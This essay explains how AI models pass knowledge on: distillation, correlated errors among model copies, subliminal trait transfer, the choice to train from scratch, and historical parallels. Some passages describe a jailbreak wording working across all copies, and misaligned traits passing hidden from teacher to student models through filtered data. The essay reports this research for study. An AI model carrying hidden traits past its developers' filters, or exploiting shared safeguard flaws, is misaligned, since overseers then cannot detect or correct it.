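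Patel thinks distillation explains why companies that publish their weights keep up so well. He cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek similarly estimates that its V4 model is three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Patel argues that a follower can extract good data through a public interface, but not a rival's training settings, tricks or small design improvements. He concludes that most progress comes from data, because catching up would have been harder if it came from those secrets.

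*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by someone at the AI company Zyphra, disagrees. Its author says copied data mostly gives a model a start in reasoning, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. That requires varied practice tasks, reliable checks on the answers and good engineering, which a company can't get by copying replies. DeepSeek's original R1 work showed that reinforcement learning could produce reasoning without such a start, though less efficiently and with some odd results. The author expects Chinese companies would slow down only a little without access to American models.

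The essay also argues that American companies do something similar when they pay experts to write out solutions. Chinese companies could hire their own experts, but copying a model is cheaper and easier. Zyphra itself distils from other models, so the author knows the practice firsthand but also has a reason to defend it.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent Chinese companies distil because they are short of good data, while those inside large technology groups can use data from the group's other businesses. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large groups distilling. Anthropic later accused Alibaba, one of the largest, which weakens the argument, although companies with their own data may still depend less on distillation.

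Patel's argument also assumes that methods stay secret, but many don't. DeepSeek publishes detailed reports, and Motif Technologies followed the design of DeepSeek-V3 when it trained its model to predict several tokens at once. This openness helps explain how open developers keep up with one another, but not how they keep up with American companies that publish much less. The open developers may have worked out equivalent methods themselves.

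A lag of a few months fits several of these explanations. A company that depended on copying would always be somewhat behind because it would have to wait for each new teacher model, but a company that did its own research with less computing power might be just as far behind. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) takes the possibility of dependence on copying seriously and warns that each generation of American models that Chinese companies distil makes a lasting contribution to Chinese AI.

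Cutting off access would be the clearest test. The lag should then grow if Patel is right and hardly change if the Zyphra author is. Nobody has managed this so far. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) still lists distillation among the misuse the company disrupted up to August, and Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

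## What identical copies lose in variety

Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, habits and blind spots, so when one makes a mistake, the rest will probably make it too. In a large human population, one person may notice what everybody else has missed. This difference may weaken one of Dwarkesh Patel's reasons for expecting automated firms to out-invent human ones, which is that they could have millions of workers, and larger populations have historically produced more ideas.

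### How soon extra copies stop helping

Suppose a builder asks n copies of a model what a bridge will cost and averages their answers. Each answer's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, one copy's error gives no clue to another's, and if it is 1, all the errors are the same. The n errors added together have variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², where the second part comes from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

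σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding copies shrinks (1 − ρ)/n but does not change ρ. The table shows the typical error of the average when a single copy's typical error is 10 percent.

| Copies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 7.1% | 9.5% |

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a million copies' estimates is no more accurate than that of two independent estimators. In general, n copies whose errors have correlation ρ are as accurate as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimators, which is at most 1/ρ. The formula assumes that the errors average out to zero. If every copy tends to guess 5 percent too high, the average will too, however many copies there are.

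### How alike the errors are

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how strongly language models' errors correlate on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, which makes thirty worth about 1.65 independent ones.

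Teams of thirty copies typically reduced the error by only 1.7 percent, whereas independent answers with no shared bias would have reduced it by 74 to 79 percent. On any one question, the copies' answers varied independently, but around a wrong value. Three rounds of debate removed 93 percent of the copies' disagreement but hardly changed the error they shared.

These models are much weaker than the best ones, but stronger models don't seem to be more varied. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when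 they came from different companies. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

Forecasting allows a rough comparison with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. By the formula, an unlimited crowd of such models is equivalent to 1.3 independent forecasters, compared with between three and ten for an unlimited crowd of such people.

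Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. Voting cannot fix these failures, because none of the models gave the right answer. The 5.2 percent figure is uncertain because it rests on so few problems.

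Voting among models can fail even when one of them gives the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The majority was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, because the models that failed usually picked the same wrong option.

Not every study finds such similar errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, though most of the other models it tested correlated at around 0.9 with one another. In the forecasting study, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. So how much a second model adds seems to depend a lot on the task and the pair of models.

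### Similar ideas

For tasks with no single right answer, the worry is that models keep offering the same few ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly answered that time is a river.

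Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original study compared these scores only with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be low. In their own comparison, pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request typically scored about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. The critics also found that time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Even so, 80.5 percent of the answers about time that they collected from 15 newer models used the river metaphor.

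Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. The river is an ancient metaphor, so people might choose it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online for answers, but suspected most of the replies came from AI and dropped the comparison.

### Groups that stay partly separate

Human groups can also lose variety by sharing too much. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had 144 students work in groups of six to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Players mixed three ingredients at a time, and certain mixtures unlocked a new and better ingredient. Discoveries followed two lines, A and B, each three steps long. To go further, a group had to combine the third ingredient from A with the third from B.

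In twelve of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each of the 72 trials. Each of the other twelve groups worked as three separate pairs for the first 36 trials, and then players occasionally visited another pair. Half of the fully connected groups finished line A and a third finished line B, but none finished both. Seven of the twelve partly separated groups finished both, and all seven then combined them.

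The fully connected groups did better at first. Players copied a useful new ingredient within two trials almost 70 percent of the time, so the whole group followed whichever line raised scores first. Exploring the other line meant accepting lower scores for a while. On average, these groups found their best remedy after only 35 trials.

Derex and Boyd designed their task so that progress required both lines, which many real problems do not. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, groups searched a map for the most rewarding spot, and better-connected groups did better. Derex and Boyd reply that players in that experiment could reach any spot in one move, so a group stuck in a poor area could easily leave it. They also accept that separation does more harm outside the laboratory, because small isolated groups tend to lose skills.

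Later work mostly supports keeping populations partly connected, rather than fully connected or isolated. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* (Cantor, Chimento and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which fully connected populations took 65 percent longer to combine two lines of discovery than populations with random, partial connections. No single pattern of connections was always best, and more structured networks spread discoveries more slowly. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) found that an intermediate degree of separation worked best in its model.

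There is less new evidence from people. An experiment with 1,620 participants, *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence*, found that groups were better at leaving an outdated solution for a new one when most members could not share directly with each other. A 2018 replication project confirmed a result from *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (Derex, Beugin and colleagues, 2013), but that result is about group size, not separation.

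AI systems should lose less skill from separation than people do, since a model's weights don't degrade when it works alone. But identical copies tend to make the same choices even when they never communicate. Suppose three isolated teams each choose line A or B. If both are equally likely, all three teams choose the same line a quarter of the time. If the teams are copies with a 95 percent preference for A, they do so 86 percent of the time. Something other than separation has to create differences between copies before separation can preserve them.

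### Flaws that spread with the skill

An exact copy of a model has the same flaws as well as the same skills. If a certain wording gets one copy to ignore its safety rules, it will probably work on the others, and an attacker can test it on one copy before using it on thousands. People pass on faults too. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) found in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration* that learning from others preserves useless theories along with useful ones. But people copy imperfectly and learn from different teachers, so a bad habit rarely reaches everyone in a profession.

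Shared flaws are also hard to catch, because a copy reviews another copy's work poorly. When Kim's team had one language model grade the answers of others, it scored models weaker than itself too highly, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of them were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, but a good applicant whom the models undervalued would have few other chances of an interview.

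### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A flaw can pass to a new model through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard replies containing anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

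In the original experiments, a student model trained on a teacher's numbers picked up the teacher's preference when both started from the same model, but not when their starting weights were unrelated. In a simplified example, a single weight, w, affects both the numbers a model generates and how strongly its answers favor cats. Training the teacher to favor cats raises w from 1 to 1.2, which also slightly changes its numbers. Training a student that starts at w = 1 to reproduce those numbers raises its w, so its answers favor cats more too. In an unrelated model, the weights that affect numbers may have little to do with cats, so the student can match the numbers without picking up the preference.

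Real models have billions of weights, but the argument carries over to a small first step of training. Let Δ_T be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs on the number lists respond to changes in its weights. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, where η is the learning rate. Then

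Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

So the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the training data is about. The result doesn't guarantee that the trait will appear, and it applies only to students with the same starting point as the teacher.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that telling a teacher model to love cats shifted its internal numbers in roughly one direction, and that the student learned to shift its own in nearly the same direction. Reversing the student's shift removed more than half of its preference for cats. The researchers think the effect stays within one model because other models represent the same idea in a different direction.

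Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It depended on LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the weights, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers with the same prompt as in training, and in 13 percent with none. The original model mentioned them in 9 percent.

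*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that the effect is more general, occurring without LoRA and between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. But sharing starting weights made it much stronger when students learned from numbers. The table covers small models of the same design, and the last column includes only students whose preference rose above that of every comparison student.

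| What teacher and student shared | Students above every comparison student | Typical rise in preference |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

On-policy distillation weakens this protection. When the teacher scored text that the student had written, preferences passed between different models about as readily as between copies of the same model. The teacher's probabilities cover animal names even when the text contains none, so the student gets a more direct hint of its preferences. Ignoring those names during training greatly reduced the effect but did not always remove it.

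A liking for cats is harmless, but *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misaligned behaviour can also pass from teacher to student through on-policy distillation. Testing a student only for the teacher's known trait may miss related ones, because in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) students also came to prefer things similar to the teacher's favourite, sometimes more than the favourite itself. Developers who distil one model into the next therefore can't rely on filtering the text to keep from passing on flaws they haven't noticed.

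### Making copies differ

Developers can make their copies differ. The easiest way is to have each copy choose its words more randomly, but in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests this changed a team's error by about 1 percent at most. Different instructions have a larger effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in the manner of a poet known for startling imagery, the answers became much more varied by their main measures. The most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

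Training copies differently, or using models from several companies, adds more variety but often means including weaker models. Mixing five similarly accurate models reduced the error on Fermi questions by 6.6 percent compared with teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Chen likewise found that a varied group beat repeated answers from one model when the models were of similar quality, but that combining models rarely beat the best one.

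Variety matters less when a computer can check the answers, as it can with a formal proof or a program that has to pass tests, because one success is then enough. If a model solves a problem on 1 percent of attempts, 300 independent attempts will include at least one success 95 percent of the time. Copies can still waste many attempts on problems that their shared habits keep them from ever solving.

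### Fixing every copy at once

Exact copying also makes flaws easier to fix. A hospital that discovers a common mistake among its doctors has to retrain them one by one, and some will slip back into old habits. A developer that finds a flaw in its model can correct the weights or the system prompt once and update every copy it runs. Running many copies also reveals rare flaws sooner. A fault that appears once in a million conversations might never show up in one doctor's career, but it would appear about ten times a day in a service with ten million daily conversations.

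Someone still has to recognise those cases as faults, and reviewers that share the model's blind spots may not. The correction also doesn't reach copies that other people have downloaded or student models already trained on the faulty one. A bad correction spreads as fast as a good one, so a cautious developer would try any correction on a small share of users first.

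## Why new frontier models are still largely trained from scratch

Companies reuse an older model's weights for many of their releases. But when they build a new base model, the pretrained network that a whole series of releases shares, they usually start from random weights and train it on tens of trillions of tokens. This looks wasteful because they could copy an older model's weights for almost nothing and start training from those, which is called a warm start.

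### Which recent models started afresh

The EU's AI Act has made it easier to find out where a model came from, because it requires companies to publish a summary of what they trained their general-purpose models on (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). According to Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025, is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Later members of the family, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are based on it. Google describes its open Gemma 4 family in the same way. "Based on" could mean that Gemini 3.5 Flash started from Gemini 3 Pro's weights or that it learned from Gemini 3 Pro's outputs.

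GPT-6 Astra isn't a modification of an earlier model either, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The evidence on OpenAI's earlier models is second-hand. *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's view that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all rested on base models from the time of GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. OpenAI has never confirmed this, but it fits The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, which dates the next full retraining to April 2026. If both accounts are right, OpenAI kept building its main models on an old base for nearly two years, even though it trained a newer one, GPT-4.5, in between.

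A shortage of chips helps explain the wait. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of the size people expected for GPT-5 would have used about half of them for three months. For a time, training an existing base model to reason gave comparable improvements at a tiny fraction of the cost.

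Companies have since gone back to large pretraining runs, which still produce better models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, discusses an OpenAI chart of base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. In that chart, the models were still getting better at predicting code they had not seen in training.

### Designs and vocabularies that old weights don't fit

DeepSeek's V4 models show how much a new design can change. As a language model writes, its attention layers read stored entries for the earlier text. DeepSeek's previous design kept an entry for every token, whereas V4 compresses groups of tokens into single entries. DeepSeek reports that, with a million tokens of text, the largest V4 model needs 10 percent of the memory that V3.2 needed for these entries and 27 percent of the computation per token. V4 also replaces the single channel that carries signals from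 layer to layer with several parallel ones. Training had fitted the old weights to one entry per token and one channel, so many would not work properly in the new network.

Developers can sometimes reuse an existing model when they change the design. DeepSeek made V3.2 by adding a form of attention that takes less compute to an existing model and training it further. Replacing several parts at once is harder, because each part was trained to work with the others. DeepSeek pretrained both V4 models from scratch.

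A new tokenizer causes a similar problem. The first layer of a language model holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose the old tokenizer cut "unhappily" into "unhapp" and "ily", and the new one cuts it into "un" and "happily". The model may have no trained numbers for "happily", and its later layers were trained on the old pieces. Engineers can copy the numbers for tokens that both vocabularies contain, but the model has to learn the rest.

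Developers can avoid this by keeping the old vocabulary or using somebody else's. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a model with about a trillion weights that uses OpenAI's tokenizer. Microsoft's own tokenizers had worked somewhat better, but OpenAI's fitted the tools Microsoft already had. So a change of vocabulary alone rarely forces a company to train from scratch.

### Data that a developer wants to leave out

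A change in training data is a stronger reason to start from scratch when a developer cares where its model's knowledge came from. Microsoft wanted its model to learn from people rather than imitate other AI models, so it used no machine-written text in pretraining and tried to remove such text from the web pages it collected. It also removed common test questions, which can inflate a model's scores. Starting from an older model's weights could have brought back what that model had learned from that material, because nobody can reliably delete particular knowledge from a trained model.

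A developer that only wants to add newer text has less reason to train from scratch. But it has to keep mixing in old text to prevent catastrophic forgetting, which reduces the savings.

### How quickly an old training run loses its value

Old weights also lose value because later developers can reproduce them more cheaply. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Chips also deliver 1.35 times as much computation for the same money each year, so a budget goes about four times as far as it did the year before.

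This limits how long a single training run should last. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and a run has to keep the chips and methods it began with. A run lasting S years then achieves an amount of training proportional to

S · e^(−gS)

where e^g is the yearly improvement, here 4.05, so g is about 1.40. A longer run has more time but has to start earlier, with worse methods. The best length is 1/g, which is 0.715 years or 8.6 months. That is also Epoch AI's central estimate, with a likely range of 6 to 14 months.

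A warm start is more flexible, since the developer can move the old weights to new chips and adopt some new methods, but it may save little computation. Suppose methods have become nine times more efficient in two years, and the new run will use ten times as much computation as the old one. Matching the old model would now take a ninth of the original computation, which is about 1 percent of what the new run will use. A warm start would save only that 1 percent, even if it preserved all of the old model's knowledge.

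Some developers report much faster progress than Epoch AI's average. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a base model that predicts unseen code, research papers and mathematics about as well as DeepSeek's largest V4 base model. Magic, a small AI company, trained it with about a fiftieth of the computation, for roughly $500,000. The comparison covers predicting text, not completing tasks, but it suggests that better training methods can help far more than reusing old weights.

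### Learning rates that have run down

Training normally ends with small updates, so that the model settles on good weights. In *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, Unlu (2026) trained a model with 8.5 million weights and lowered the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003 by the end. At the final rate, the model would need roughly ten times as many updates to move its weights as far as at the higher rate. Raising the rate again speeds up learning but can undo some of the final fine adjustments.

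A developer can avoid this problem by saving a checkpoint before the learning rate falls, which is easy with the now common schedule that keeps the rate constant for most of the run. Someone who downloads only the finished weights has neither that checkpoint nor the optimizer state, which consists of running averages of recent gradients that training software uses to scale each update.

Unlu compared several ways of carrying weights and optimizer state into a model twice as wide. Over the first 16 updates, copying the small model's behaviour exactly worked best. Over 128 updates, exact copying still worked best when the data was shuffled and some units were randomly switched off, but another method worked better when the data came in a fixed order. A short trial can therefore favour the wrong starting point for a long run. These were tiny models trained on children's stories, so the result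 may not apply to large ones.

### Networks that stop learning well

A network that has trained for a long time can lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2023) trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the level of a simpler network with no hidden layers.

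According to *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026), loss of plasticity tends to go along with inactive units and growing weights. Many networks use hidden units that output max(0, wx + b), where x is the input. If wx + b becomes negative for every input, the unit's output and gradient are always zero, so training can't revive it. Large weights also slow learning, because an update of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by a tenth but a weight of 10 by only a thousandth.

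In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2020) found that a warm start can do harm even when the task stays the same. They trained an image network on half of its data and then on all of the data. The network fitted the training images as well as one trained on all the data from the start, but did worse on new images. Shrinking the weights and adding random noise before the second stage removed most of the difference.

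It is unclear how much loss of plasticity matters for large language models. Dohare's network faced one abrupt change of task after another, while pretraining mixes all subjects throughout. Developers also routinely train finished base models further and get large improvements. Loss of plasticity is therefore probably a less important reason for training a new model from scratch than better methods and new designs.

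### Growing a small model into a larger one

A new base model is often larger than the old one, so the old weights can fill only part of it. Mallik and colleagues, in May 2026, tested when this partial head start is worthwhile. They placed the old weights in a larger network, filled the remaining positions with zeros, and then calculated

W_new = 0.4 · W_padded + noise

W_padded is the enlarged set of weights, and the noise is a small random number added to each. An old weight of 1 starts at about 0.4, and a new one starts near zero. Shrinking the old weights keeps them from dominating the network. The noise makes the new units differ. Without it, they could receive identical updates and never learn different things.

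The team trained language models with 14 million to 1.2 billion weights on 10, 20 or 30 tokens per weight. Within a few updates, the enlarged models caught up with the small model they came from, and they then learned faster than models that started from random weights. Doubling the number of weights gave the most reliable benefit. The advantage shrank as models were enlarged by more, and beyond a certain factor, training from scratch was at least as good. This makes sense because the old weights make up half of a model twice the size but only a tenth of one ten times the size.

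The benefit also faded with longer training and was most reliable at 20 tokens per weight or fewer. Frontier models are usually trained on more than that. Microsoft's model was trained on 30 trillion tokens in its main pretraining run, about 31 for each of its 962 billion weights. But it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 34.7 billion weights for any one token, and counting only those gives about 865 tokens per weight. Mallik's models used all their weights for every token, so it's unclear from the study which ratio to compare with the 20-token figure.

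Net2Net, an older technique, enlarges a network by duplicating units, so that the larger network initially gives exactly the same outputs as the original. It did worse than the shrinking method. In the largest language-model comparisons, models trained from scratch eventually beat the ones enlarged this way. Mallik and colleagues suggest that the duplicated units are too alike for the network to make full use of its new size.

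The study's main comparison left out the cost of training the small model. That makes sense for someone who has downloaded free weights, or for a company that has already paid for the old model. A company that trained a small model only to enlarge it would have to include that cost.

### Growth within a single run

More favourable evidence for reuse comes from *UpLoop*, by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who enlarged a model during training. They started with a quarter of the final number of layers, doubled it after about 10 percent of the tokens, and doubled it again after 23 percent, each time by copying the partly trained layers. Shallower models need less computation per token, and the team used the computation saved to run the middle layers more than once per token in the last 56 percent of training.

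At 1.3 billion weights, the resulting model averaged 27.5 on 22 tests, compared with 23.0 for an ordinary model trained with the same computation and data. Two thirds of that gain came from three tests of tracking variables. Scores fell on three of the four tests that required recalling facts without a text to consult.

The repeated layers account for some of the gain, but growing the model seems to help too. In a comparison at 370 million weights, a model that used repeated layers from the beginning needed 20 percent more computation than a grown model and still predicted text slightly less well.

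These models were trained on 100 tokens per weight, well beyond the range where Mallik's team found warm starts dependable. Unlike Mallik's team, Liang's team added layers instead of widening them, copied the optimizer state as well as the weights, and reached full depth early in the run. Growing a model within a run also avoids most of the obstacles to reusing weights from one generation to the next, because the data, vocabulary and basic design stay the same. It may be a useful way to save computation while each generation still starts from random weights.

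### OpenAI Five and Rerun

OpenAI carried the weights of OpenAI Five through a long series of redesigns and then tested what training from scratch would have achieved. The system played Dota 2, a five-against-five video game, and beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the project.

Training lasted ten months, during which the game itself received updates and the team kept changing the network and the information it received. To avoid starting over each time, the team performed what it called surgery, which moves the old weights into a new network that initially plays in the same way:

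π_new(o) = π_old(o) for every observation o

π gives the probabilities of the system's possible actions. Suppose the team wants to add a hidden unit. It gives the unit random incoming weights but sets all its outgoing weights to zero, so the unit has no effect at first. Training can then change the outgoing weights and put the unit to use. The team performed more than twenty surgeries, about one every two weeks.

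After the championship match, the team trained a new system, called Rerun, from random weights with the final design and settings.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 10 months | 2 months |
| Computation (petaflop/s-days) | about 770 | about 150 |
| Games won between the two final versions | under 2% | over 98% |

(A petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day at a million billion operations per second.) The system trained from scratch used a fifth as much computation as OpenAI Five, which had kept its weights, and beat it in almost every game. Surgery had preserved OpenAI Five's skill at each change, but something in its long training history seems to have limited how well it played.

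Rerun needed only 150 petaflop/s-days of compute partly because the team already knew what to build. That figure doesn't cover the ten months the team had spent finding the right design and settings. The team estimated that retraining from scratch after every major surgery would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40. So it made sense to reuse the trained model while the design kept changing, and to start over once the design had settled. Companies now do something similar when they build several releases on one base model and then train a new one from scratch using what they have learned.

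### What one generation passes to the next

A new model that starts with random weights still inherits a great deal from older ones, much of it as data. Older models can sort good web pages from bad ones, rewrite confusing explanations and produce worked solutions. Google says it used Gemini 3 models and fine-tuned versions of internal models to write some of the training data for the Gemini 3 family. It also trains on some users' conversations with Gemini.

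Older models can also serve as teachers in distillation, and developers can reuse practice environments to train new models. A programming environment, for example, might contain a faulty program and tests that a correct repair has to pass. Any model that can read and edit files can train in it, regardless of its weights. These environments take a lot of work to build, and a developer can keep adding to them as its models improve.

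Engineers keep the code and training recipes as well, and often take ideas from competitors. DeepSeek's V4 uses the same method of predicting several tokens at once as V3. Microsoft's model follows Google's Gemma 3 in alternating five layers that use only nearby text with one that uses all of it. Part of its mixture-of-experts design comes from Nvidia.

Recipes improve through testing. Microsoft AI tries each proposed change on a series of models of increasing size, because many improvements that help small models fade in larger ones. It first fits a curve to its current recipe:

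L = A · C^(−α) + E

L is the loss, C is the cost of training, and A, α and E are constants. For a proposed change, it then calculates

efficiency gain = cost for the current recipe to reach a given loss ÷ cost with the change

A value above 1 favours the change. Microsoft tested a design with experts in every layer instead of every second layer. The better of two versions scored 1.03 when measured by the number of operations but only 0.82 when measured by time, so the company kept its existing design. When a change passes, Microsoft adds it to the recipe and tests later changes against the updated version. The large model uses the lessons from the small test models but not their weights.

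### A model that learned to reason without older models' solutions

Developers don't need every part of this inheritance. Many train new models on reasoning written by older ones, but Microsoft didn't do this for MAI-Thinking-1. After pretraining and a further stage with more science, mathematics and code, the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Microsoft says the model had no earlier exposure to reasoning traces, the long written working that reasoning models produce before they answer.

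The finished model solved 97.0 percent of the problems in AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students, and 52.8 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. Microsoft describes it as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests. These results support the Zyphra author's argument that reinforcement learning can produce strong reasoning without copied solutions.

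The model was still far from self-taught. It was trained on 30 trillion tokens of human writing, used OpenAI's vocabulary and benefited from years of published research on how to train such systems. Microsoft also used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Some machine-written text may have passed the filters, since nobody can recognise all of it. Microsoft accepts that distillation is a faster way to acquire skills, but argues that skills learned by imitation are less robust and harder to steer in long reinforcement learning runs. Measuring how much that matters would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained on another model's reasoning.

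### New models and new generations of people

In some ways a new base model is like a child with better books and schools than its grandparents had. Neither inherits the previous generation's learned skills directly, but both can learn from material with clearer explanations, well-chosen exercises and fewer discredited ideas. A student today can learn calculus from a good textbook in a year or two, although mathematicians took generations to work it out.

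Better training materials have not yet reduced the amount of data used to train new AI models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and its largest V4 model on 33 trillion, which is 165,000 times Patel's figure for a human childhood. This is partly because developers use their improved methods to build more capable models instead of cheaper ones. Similarly, children in most countries now spend many more years at school than their great-grandparents did.

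Engineers can also redesign the learner, whereas schools have to work with much the same kind of brain in every generation. These redesigns are a large part of why old weights stop fitting new models. A developer pays for pretraining only once per model generation, so it can afford to start again every year or two.

Training from scratch can still lose useful skills. An old model may have learned a skill from data the developer no longer has, or from training that nobody recorded, and the new model won't necessarily learn it. But a developer that has kept the old weights can run the old model, test what it can do and use it as a teacher for the new one.

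## What cheaper transmission of knowledge did in history

People have made knowledge much easier to pass on several times in history, though they have never been able to copy a skill exactly. Printing cut the price of books, apprentices learned from masters outside their own families, and governments paid for translations and opened patent libraries. Economists have tried to measure the value of these changes. Their estimates give a rough idea of what to expect from AI skill that is almost free to copy, although it is often hard to tell whether easier access to knowledge caused the progress that followed.

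### Printing presses and city growth

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press with movable type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500 printers were working in 205 European cities, and the price of books had fallen by two thirds. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared the growth of these cities with that of cities without presses, allowing for differences in size, location and institutions. Few records of income survive for individual cities, so Dittmar used population instead and measured growth in log points:

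growth = ln(population in 1600 ÷ population in 1500)

Cities with an early press grew by an extra 0.19 log points over the century, making them about 21 percent larger than they would otherwise have been. The same cities had shown no clear advantage between 1400 and 1500.

Printers may still have picked places that were about to do well. Dittmar therefore made a second estimate based on distance from Mainz. Nearly all early printers were German, and most had learned the trade from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices, so cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press. If distance from Mainz affected growth only through printing, comparing near and distant cities should isolate the effect of the press. The second estimate was 0.58 log points, an increase of nearly 80 percent, but the margin of error runs from almost nothing to a tripling.

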